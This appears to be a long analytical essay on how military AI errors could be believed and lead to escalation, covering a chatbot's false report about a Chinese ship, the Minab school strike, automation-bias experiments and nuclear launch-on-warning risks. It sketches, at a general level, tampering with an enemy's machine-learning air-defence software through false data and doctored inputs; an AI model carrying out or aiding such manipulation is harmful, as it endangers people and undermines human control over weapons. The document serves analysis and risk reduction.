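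The problem becomes hard to see when it crosses agencies. Suppose the navy and the foreign intelligence service use different products that run on the same language model, and both misread the same intercepted phrase. The leader receives a report from each and reasonably treats them as independent evidence. Each agency may have made a good choice individually. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave them worse off together, because it makes their failures coincide. The Pentagon's move from one cleared AI vendor to eight reduces this risk only to the extent that the vendors' models make different errors.

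After a model reads a photograph, a check that uses different physical evidence, such as radar, is more likely to err independently than a second model reading the same photograph. A human analyst can help for the same reason, if the analyst sees the raw evidence and not just the software's summary. But people are not fully independent of language models, because the models learn from human writing. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors followed a pattern similar to the models' even before ChatGPT existed, though this finding rests on only five categories of question.

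### What a fix can cost

Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate by making the system demand stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but also cuts detection from 99 percent to 80 percent. An alarm is now right 44 percent of the time instead of 9 percent, but the system misses 20 of every 100 attacks instead of one. The Llama results in *HalluLens* show the same trade-off in language models that decline more questions.

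Protecting a model against deceptive inputs has a different drawback. Engineers can add doctored images with correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the fine patterns an attacker would alter. But some of those patterns also helped it recognise real objects, so it tends to become less accurate on ordinary pictures. This is one form of the trade-off between robustness and performance that CSET describes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for choosing between such goals.

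Some fixes avoid this trade-off. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration by up to 26 percent, without retraining, by showing a model its own answer as though the user had written it. But most choices between robustness and ordinary performance depend on how often the enemy will try to deceive the system. Engineers have to guess this in peacetime, and the enemy may change its behaviour once it knows what they chose.

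### Facts, intentions and judgement

Machine learning needs ground truth, meaning examples with answers known to be correct. To help a model identify launchers, someone can take a closer photograph of an object, label the image correctly and add it to the training data. But there is almost no ground truth for intentions, such as whether a launcher's owner plans to fire.

Engineers could train a model on past crises, using whether an attack followed as a substitute for what the government intended. But the data would then count a government as peaceful if it wanted to attack and lost its nerve, or if it planned to attack until its neighbour raised the alert, perhaps because of a warning. A government that stumbled into war without wanting it would count as an aggressor. Games don't have this problem, because the rules settle who won. A program can also play itself millions of times and learn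 from each result, which is impossible with a real event like the Cuban missile crisis.

Models can still forecast events, if not intentions. In Spiro's study the best model had a Brier score of 0.161, better than the 0.25 for always saying "50 percent" but well behind the 0.084 of the human forecasters' combined prediction. After he removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the three models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, barely better than that 0.25. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because his filter removed questions that all three answered confidently and correctly, some of which will have been merely easy. The models are also about two years old, and current ones may do much better. But most Metaculus questions don't concern a government that is trying to hide its plans.

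CSET's brief recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people. People have no ground truth about intentions either, and have often misread them, so the case for human interpretation can't rest on superior accuracy alone. But people can draw on a private conversation with the other side's ambassador, and can ask the other side a question and see how it reacts.

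*Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay in the journal International Security, makes a broader argument for the human role. They see AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. They define prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, and judgement, which a decision also needs, as working out what one values and what is at stake. When prediction becomes easier, organisations use more of it, and good data and good judgement become more valuable because the predictions are useless without them. AI should therefore do best where data is plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in much of logistics. It should do worst in strategy and command, where data is poor and the goals are in dispute. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to attack the data and confuse the judgement, which would make human decisions more important in war.

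In the warning example, suppose the leader must either strike on an alarm or wait, and a strike would fully prevent a real attack. If the alarm is right 9 percent of the time, striking makes sense only if suffering a real attack would be more than ten times as bad as striking by mistake. Software can help predict how likely the alarm is to be right, but how bad a mistaken war would be is a judgement that more satellite images can't settle. Her uncertainty about the system makes that judgement harder too. If the false-alarm rate could be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, the point at which striking makes sense could be anywhere from a real attack being about as bad as a mistaken strike to its being about 100 times as bad. Two reasonable advisers who agree about the stakes could then give her opposite advice if they assumed different rates.

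In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that militaries should focus less on the model's reliability alone and more on how well people and machines reason together. This is sensible for a staff that uses the same software every day and learns how it behaves. The advice helps less with rare warnings, because the team gets almost no practice on real cases and still needs to know how often the alarm is false.

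Prediction and judgement are also harder to separate in practice than Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms suggest. Someone has to decide how much evidence should trigger the alarm, and that choice weighs missed attacks against false alarms. If an engineer makes it during development, he makes part of the leader's judgement for her, perhaps years before the crisis and without knowing what it would be about.

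## How a wrong output comes to be believed and acted on

Before a wrong output can lead to an attack, several people usually have to accept it, and any of them could stop it. During the American war with Iran in 2026, officials called off an operation that was based on a false report when aircraft were already in the air. In another case, nobody noticed the error in time, and missiles hit a school.

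### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynetnews retold it in detail.

An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The intelligence had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report, and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting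 ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found the error.

The first use of AI produced the false claim. Language models tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions, and a manifest leaves many gaps. For example, it might list a pump or an alloy that has both civilian and nuclear uses, without showing what the buyer wants it for. The second use may have done as much damage, even if it added no false claim. Most officers would probably have doubted a pasted chatbot answer, but a document in the standard format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, because until recently only an analyst could have written one.

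CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. That difference may not matter much, since a former senior official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, called the government's tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN. CENTCOM, the Middle East headquarters, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The September coverage therefore contains no official confirmation or denial.

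One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about what Beijing would have done, and China might have limited itself to a furious protest. It is unclear why officials took a second look. A rule may have required it, which would mean the safeguard worked, though very late. Or the United States may have been lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious. Luck is quite plausible, since officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Another source said this was not an isolated case, but nobody has published a count of such reports, and one near miss can't establish how common they are.

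### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

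As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike. Bloomberg reported that month that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not yet directly accepted blame. The following account therefore comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

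These accounts largely agree about the data. The school building was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. When the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to CENTCOM, the building still had a military label.

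None of these errors required AI. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. The compound had probably been on such a list for years, so no software needed to suggest it. Albergotti thought AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

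Bloomberg's September account of the investigation gives AI a larger role. Officials said some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed while its users rely on it for something it doesn't do. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

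An earlier CNN report fits less well with this account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Staff who dismiss a software warning are trusting the software too little. Perhaps the alerts concerned only a record's age, while staff expected Maven to detect when the record's contents no longer matched the site. Or perhaps different people made the two mistakes. The unpublished report may show whether either explanation is correct.

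The public evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the wrong label came from people, and unnamed officials say there was too much trust in software that did not correct it. The evidence doesn't establish that Maven proposed or ranked the school as a target. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target independently. Air Force Times, in its coverage of the strike, cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures measure how well objects are recognized in images, and nobody has shown that image recognition played any part in labeling the school.

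### Why more reviewers did not help

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), legal advisers and commanders all handled the target. Confidence that the target was military reportedly stayed high throughout.

Extra reviewers who share a mistake add little protection, just like a second warning system with the same fault as the first. These reviewers apparently all started from the same database entry, and none had a reason to question it. If that entry listed a school as a naval facility, a lawyer could reason correctly about whether the facility was a lawful target and still approve a strike on the school.

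The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map the people and buildings around a target and work out less dangerous ways to strike it. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site, according to officials familiar with the investigation. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it for this strike.

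### How doubts disappear on the way up

Reports also get shorter as they move from analysts to commanders, and editors often cut the doubts first. In the missile-launcher example, an analyst might write that software gives a 60 percent chance that the launchers have dispersed to fire, based on one image. The shift summary says they have probably dispersed, and the morning briefing says they have dispersed. Each editor has dropped only a few words, but the leader now hears the claim as fact and has no way to know that it began as a score from one image.

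People believed and acted on wrong information before computers, but language models make this easier because they can turn an uncertain note into a confidently worded page in seconds. In the ship case, readers apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and the operation collapsed once officials found out. At Minab, an analyst had noted that the site had changed since it was labelled, but the note was somewhere the people choosing targets did not see it.

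A commander can't read every intercept, so some loss of detail is unavoidable. But "A chatbot identified the cargo and nobody has confirmed it" is short enough to pass on, and it would probably have prompted a check before any aircraft took off.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance from the machine, as the analyst did with the ship's cargo. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence would have made an error of omission.

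More reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This may be partly because checking reliable software rarely turns up an error. If software is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes ten minutes, an officer will need nearly 17 hours of checking, on average, to find one error. Most of that work will seem wasted, so an officer with a long queue will be tempted to skip it.

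People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's correct advice in favour of their own judgement. The same officer might make both mistakes, accepting a target list without checking it and dismissing a warning that would delay the operation, because each choice gets the work finished sooner.

Time pressure strengthens that temptation. CENTCOM had planned against many of its first-day targets for months or years, but officials told Bloomberg that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days for the final assessment and approval of more than 1,000 potential targets. A single team working around the clock for five days would have about seven minutes per target. CENTCOM had many people working in parallel, so the real figure was surely higher, but it would still have left little time to look up a building's history. Maven had meanwhile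 cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review. Bloomberg's sources describe checks under more pressure, with less time to finalise each target, although commanders could have used the time Maven saved to check doubtful targets.

The Pentagon has ordered its staff to adopt AI quickly, and veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports fast. One source said AI lets people reach bad ideas faster. The officials also thought younger analysts, who are used to these tools, may trust them too readily.

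### Testing the public and future officers

Researchers can't easily run experiments on commanders in a war, so the best evidence comes from simpler tasks. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 for their study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024. In China and Russia, they sampled only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary.

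Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets learned three features that distinguished the aircraft, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five were easier, and in the last five the researchers could hide one feature completely.

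In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Some rounds included no advice, for comparison.

The 2024 study found that automation bias depended on people's background in AI, in a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

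For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets invited.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
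| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |

The second and third rows differ because the second includes rounds with both right and wrong advice, while the third includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference is statistically significant, but cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 rounds, and the margin of error puts their 8.3 percent rate between about 4 and 12 percent.

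The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, occurring in about 45 percent of the rounds analysed. This is hard to accept because the advice was correct only about half the time, so participants would have had to reject correct advice about nine times in ten. In most of those cases, they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about following bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

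### What this says about commanders

The cadets' results count against the idea that soldiers will simply do what a computer suggests. Kahn and colleagues think military education, including West Point's training with AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets were better at the task from the start, and people who can recognise an aircraft need less advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that most people's understanding of AI hasn't changed enough to matter, which is possible but untested. A fairer comparison would survey cadets and civilian students in the same month.

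Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, whereas the public hardly reacted to this description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real headquarters if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the researchers made "extensively tested" advisers wrong as often as untested ones. The cadets were responding to a claim about quality that they couldn't verify. Officers who received the report about the Chinese ship were in a similar position, since its standard format suggested a quality that the report did not have.

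The biggest difference between the cadets and a commander is how much of the evidence they can see. In the easier rounds, a cadet had the picture and a guide to the three features, and could check the AI's answer against them. A commander usually gets a conclusion, often after several people have shortened it, and would have to ask someone else for the evidence. Cadets also worked alone, with only a tiny amount of course credit at stake. In a crisis, a commander has a staff that may already agree on an answer and superiors who want one quickly. These conditions could make commanders more or less careful than cadets, and the survey results don't show which.

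The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, the kind Bloomberg's sources describe at Minab, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had missed. Kahn and colleagues point out that individual caution may not help if the organisation's procedures require too much trust in software. They suggest repeating the study with mid-career and senior officers, and with teams. Such studies could also check the veterans' suspicion that younger analysts are too trusting, which the comparison with West Point could not do because it included nobody much older than 25.

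### The *Vincennes* in 1988

People mishandled the output of military computers long before machine learning. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter and shot it down within minutes, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, an advanced combat system that tracked aircraft by radar. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of the harm that rejecting a machine's output can do. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own wrong judgement. This slightly oversimplifies the case. According to the Navy's investigation, the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, while crew members reported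 that it was descending and sending a military one. The captain acted on his crew's reports and did not overrule a clear recommendation to hold fire.

Much of this resembles the 2026 cases. As at Minab, the correct information existed but did not reach the person deciding. The crew were short of time and expected an attack, so each false report seemed to confirm what they already believed. A general instruction to distrust computers might have helped with the Chinese ship, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the computer's data was right.

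The newer problem is that the software's output is harder to check. Aegis supplied measurements such as altitude, which a second sailor could have reread in a few seconds. The chatbot in the ship case produced an interpretation, and checking it required going back to the manifest and the intercepts. Its error also spread more widely. The mistake on the *Vincennes* arose in one control room during a few minutes of combat, whereas the analyst's report circulated across the American military and could reach officers who did not know a chatbot was involved.

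## Three routes from a failed system to a wider conflict

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship while armed personnel were preparing to board it. CSET's 2023 brief describes three ways an AI failure could lead to escalation if nobody catches it in time. In accidental escalation, an operation that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, has effects nobody ordered. In inadvertent escalation, an AI system supplies bad information and leaders act on it in a way the other side reads as hostile. In deliberate escalation, a government discovers that someone has compromised its AI, begins to doubt its own forces, and attacks while it still can. The missing launchers can illustrate all three.

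### Accidental: an operation with effects nobody ordered

The results of tampering with an enemy's machine-learning system are hard to predict, because the attacker usually understands the system even less well than the engineers who built it.

Suppose the neighbour wants to fly a drone along the coast to look for the launchers. Its cyber unit feeds false data to the rival's air-defence software so that it will ignore the drone. This works, but the false data also changes how the software classifies other aircraft. An hour later, the software labels a third country's patrol plane as an incoming missile. The crew of an air-defence battery has seconds to respond and shoots the plane down without any leader ordering it. The third country blames the government that owns the battery, which finds traces of the intrusion and blames the neighbour.

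The neighbour's commanders could prevent all of this by finding out what else depends on the software before they tamper with it, but an outsider can rarely see which systems share a data feed. The worst case is a feed that also serves nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) doubts that losing a conventional war quickly would necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, but he adds that even a purely conventional conflict could put nuclear forces at risk if they share command systems with conventional ones.

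The battery's crew could also stop this sequence of events by checking the label against a radar that does not feed the same software. After the shot, the governments could still agree that it was an accident, but Horowitz points out that this is difficult when software is the cause. Here, the battery's owner would have to show foreigners its air-defence code, and the neighbour would have to admit to the intrusion.

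Automated systems can also fail without enemy interference. Horowitz cites American Patriot air-defence batteries, which fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because of false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The aircraft were American and British, so neither government mistook the shots for an attack. A rival whose aircraft were fired on during a crisis would have much less reason to believe it was an accident.

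### Inadvertent: a false report that seems to come true

According to CSET, a conflict can widen inadvertently when AI systems are insecure, inadequately trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. Even a cautious response to a false report from such a system can make the report look true.

Suppose software wrongly reports that the rival's launchers, which are in a repair shed, have dispersed to fire. The neighbour's leader doesn't want a war, so she only sends her ships out of port and arms her aircraft as a precaution. The rival notices, suspects an attack and sends its launchers onto the roads, where her satellites photograph them. Every report after the first is accurate, but together they seem to show that the rival is preparing to attack.

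Her staff can avoid this mistake by taking her own orders into account. Suppose they put the chance that the rival plans to attack at 20 percent before the new photographs arrive. A government planning an attack would disperse its launchers 90 percent of the time. A peaceful one would normally do so only 5 percent of the time, so the photographs seem to raise the chance of an attack to 82 percent. But a peaceful government that has just watched its neighbour arm its aircraft might well disperse 60 percent of the time. On that assumption, the same photographs raise the chance only to 27 percent. Software that compares activity at the base with past behaviour will in effect use the 5 percent figure unless somebody enters the leader's orders, which may be secret.

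The best time to stop is before the ships sail, when the only evidence is one unchecked report. After they sail, the leader can choose precautions that look less like preparations for an attack, such as keeping her ships away from the rival's coast. She can also ask the rival where its launchers went. The rival might lie, but her analysts can check an answer such as "in the repair shed at the north end of the base".

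### Deliberate: the fear of losing the ability to act

The deliberate route begins when technicians find that an intruder has altered software a government's forces depend on, but can't yet tell when it happened or what else the intruder reached. According to CSET, such a discovery can leave leaders unsure whether critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack, and this can drive them to escalate if war already seems close.

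Suppose striking first costs the leader's country W1, whatever the rival was planning. If she waits, her country loses W2 if the rival strikes first and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting costs p·W2 on average. Striking first therefore costs less than waiting when

p > W1/W2

With W1 = 60 and W2 = 80, she strikes only if she thinks an attack is more than 75 percent likely. Then her technicians find the tampering. She now fears that her defences would fail, which raises W2, her expected loss from being struck first, to 120. The threshold falls to 50 percent. If she puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent throughout, she waits before the discovery and strikes after it, even though she has learned nothing new about the rival's plans. In practice she would probably also suspect the rival of the tampering and raise her estimate of an attack, which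 would make her even more likely to strike.

In the table, the loss from being struck first is 80 if her defences work and 160 if they don't, so the figure of 120 could reflect an even chance that they have failed.

| Chance that the defences would fail | Expected cost of being struck first | Chance of attack above which striking first costs less |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 75% |
| 10% | 88 | 68% |
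| 25% | 100 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 50% |
| 100% | 160 | 37.5% |

Technicians could therefore do a lot to preserve peace by working quickly. If they can show within a few hours that the chance of failure is 10 percent rather than 50, the threshold rises from 50 to 68 percent. A backup that doesn't use the compromised software would help even more, because the leader would know she could still defend the country without that software.

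Doubt doesn't always push a leader towards attacking. If the intruder may have disabled the weapons she would use to strike first, W1 rises as well. If W1 goes from 60 to 90 while W2 goes from 80 to 120, the threshold is back at 75 percent. CSET mentions doubts about reliability and survivability together, but a leader who thinks her missiles may not work has reason to avoid a war, while one who thinks they work but won't survive an attack has reason to use them early.

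The calculation also leaves out her other options. She could disperse her forces, call the rival or ask an ally for help, and each could make waiting less dangerous. Under pressure, though, an adviser may present the choice as "strike or be struck", and the formula describes her situation best in that case.

### Chinese fears about American AI

Nuclear forces are the hardest case, because a mistaken attack could kill millions of people and no government has practice responding to a real nuclear attack. A state deters a nuclear attack mainly by being able to retaliate after it, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If that capability is secure, it also keeps W2 close to W1 in the formula. For example, if the loss from being struck first is 63 instead of 80, the threshold is 95 percent.

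China has a smaller second-strike force than the United States. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800. Two Chinese government white papers in 2025 repeated the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI. If China keeps that promise, its deterrent is whatever survives an enemy's first strike.

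On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published a review by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles faster, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing worries the United States could strike a weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks that, in an extreme case, Washington might rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence together, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a report on the review by Taiwan's United Daily News. A first strike would not have to destroy every missile if defences could shoot down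 the remaining few.

Ding and Jiang (2025) make a similar case in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese academic article on US-China strategic stability. They argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation in a crisis more likely. They want China to help build global rules and cooperate with the United States, but also to improve its own AI-enabled forces.

The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but much weaker evidence of what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) observes that the review does not demonstrate that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles. The review also contains no official statement from Beijing, and military researchers in any country have some incentive to describe threats that justify their budgets.

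China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and AI alone does not explain the growth. Zhang (2026) finds in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' view of who their main adversary is. By 2018, experts convened by RAND had already warned that better intelligence analysis through AI could undermine countries' confidence in their nuclear forces, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

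Still, American AI doesn't need to work perfectly to frighten Beijing. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and its enemy can find and destroy each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one missile survives and could hit a city, so the enemy's president, who would need near-certainty of destroying them all, would probably not attack. But the country's own planners would expect only about one missile to survive, and missile defences might stop it. Mere doubt about their deterrent is enough to alarm them, so a technology too weak to justify a first strike can still make the other side fear one.

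### What 90 seconds could mean

The most widely repeated claim from the review comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by integrating AI and other technologies. United Daily News and Clubic's French report *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* both call this a hypothetical scenario. Neither explains how the researchers arrived at the figure or which steps it covers.

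The claim concerns how long the American decision would take. It does not mean that Chinese leaders would have 90 seconds to respond. They can't see how long a president deliberates. Their warning begins when satellites or radar detect a launch, and a faster decision in Washington doesn't shorten the missile's flight time.

Ninety seconds is hard to believe as an estimate of the whole decision. A person speaking at an ordinary pace says about 225 words in that time, which is enough to describe a prepared plan but hardly enough for a president to ask whether the intelligence behind it is true. American officials want AI to speed up decisions and the delivery of orders, but they stress that people must remain in the process or at least supervise it, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Ninety seconds is more plausible for the steps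 before the president's decision, such as merging sensor reports and listing options.

A faster decision could still make mobile missiles easier to hit. Suppose American forces spot a launcher and then lose sight of it, and it drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. The area where it could be grows until the weapon arrives. The table gives that area in square kilometres.

| Time from sighting to order | Weapon arrives 30 minutes after the order | Weapon arrives 10 minutes after the order |
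|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,030 | 2,230 |
| 15 minutes | 2,830 | 870 |
| 90 seconds | 1,390 | 180 |

Cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 90 seconds shrinks the search area by 72 percent if the weapon needs 30 minutes to arrive, and by 92 percent if the weapon is already close. With the more distant weapon, even an instant decision would leave about 1,260 square kilometres to search because of the flight time. Roads and terrain would limit where a real launcher could go, so the actual areas would be smaller. But the proportions show that Chinese planners have most reason to fear fast decisions combined with nearby weapons and continuous tracking.

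Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well enough. To disarm a country, an attacker would have to follow all its launchers at once across a large territory, send their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. He is also sceptical about finding missile submarines. Underwater drones are small, have little power and can't easily communicate. Finding even Chinese and British submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take very large numbers of sensors. But he grants that drones could watch launchers for long periods while software merges data from many sources. He also accepts that faster progress than most experts expect would raise the risk.

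### The pull towards launch on warning

A government that fears losing its missiles can fire them once its sensors report an incoming attack, before the attack lands. This policy, called launch on warning, protects the missiles, but the government has to trust the warning, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The formula for striking first also applies here, if W1 is the harm from launching and W2 the harm from waiting when the attack is real. The alarm in the earlier example detects 99 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In a crisis where the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 50, an alarm is right about 67 percent of the time. A leader with a threshold of 75 percent would wait, but if doubts about whether her missiles would survive had lowered her threshold to 50 percent, she would launch. About one in three such launches would start a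 nuclear war by mistake.

Horowitz describes how AI could increase this pressure even if no one connects AI to a nuclear weapon. If conventional war becomes fast enough, leaders may fear that they will lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that they will die in an attack on the capital. Launch on warning then becomes more attractive, as does pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to fire. Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement.

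The Soviet Union designed its Perimeter system to make retaliation possible even if an attack had cut off the leadership. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. In principle, it could reduce the pressure to launch on warning, since a leader who is confident of retaliation can wait. But if Perimeter falsely detected an attack while communications were down, it might start a war that no leader had chosen.

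The evidence that China is moving towards launch on warning is suggestive. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the country's nuclear capabilities, and she cites research suggesting that launch orders would probably pass directly from the top military leadership to the missile units. Witnesses have told US senators that Beijing is shifting to launch on warning, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Alarm*, but their testimony is weaker evidence than a Chinese order or exercise would be. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, says fear of American AI is forcing Beijing to choose between launch on warning and the risk of losing its arsenal, but its account doesn't make clear whose decision time would shrink.

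China's silos could encourage it either to fire early or to wait. It has built about 320 of them in its northern deserts, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing work on three silo fields and on further silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. Because silos can't move, an enemy doesn't need AI to find them, and China has a reason to fire the missiles inside before they are hit. But an enemy that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640, more than a third of those the United States deploys. The silos would therefore make a first strike more difficult, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

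China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first wouldn't rule out a launch on a false warning. Leaders who launched on a true warning could say they were retaliating. If the warning was false, they would have used nuclear weapons first while believing they had kept the promise.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors what the warning meant, and he correctly reported a malfunction.

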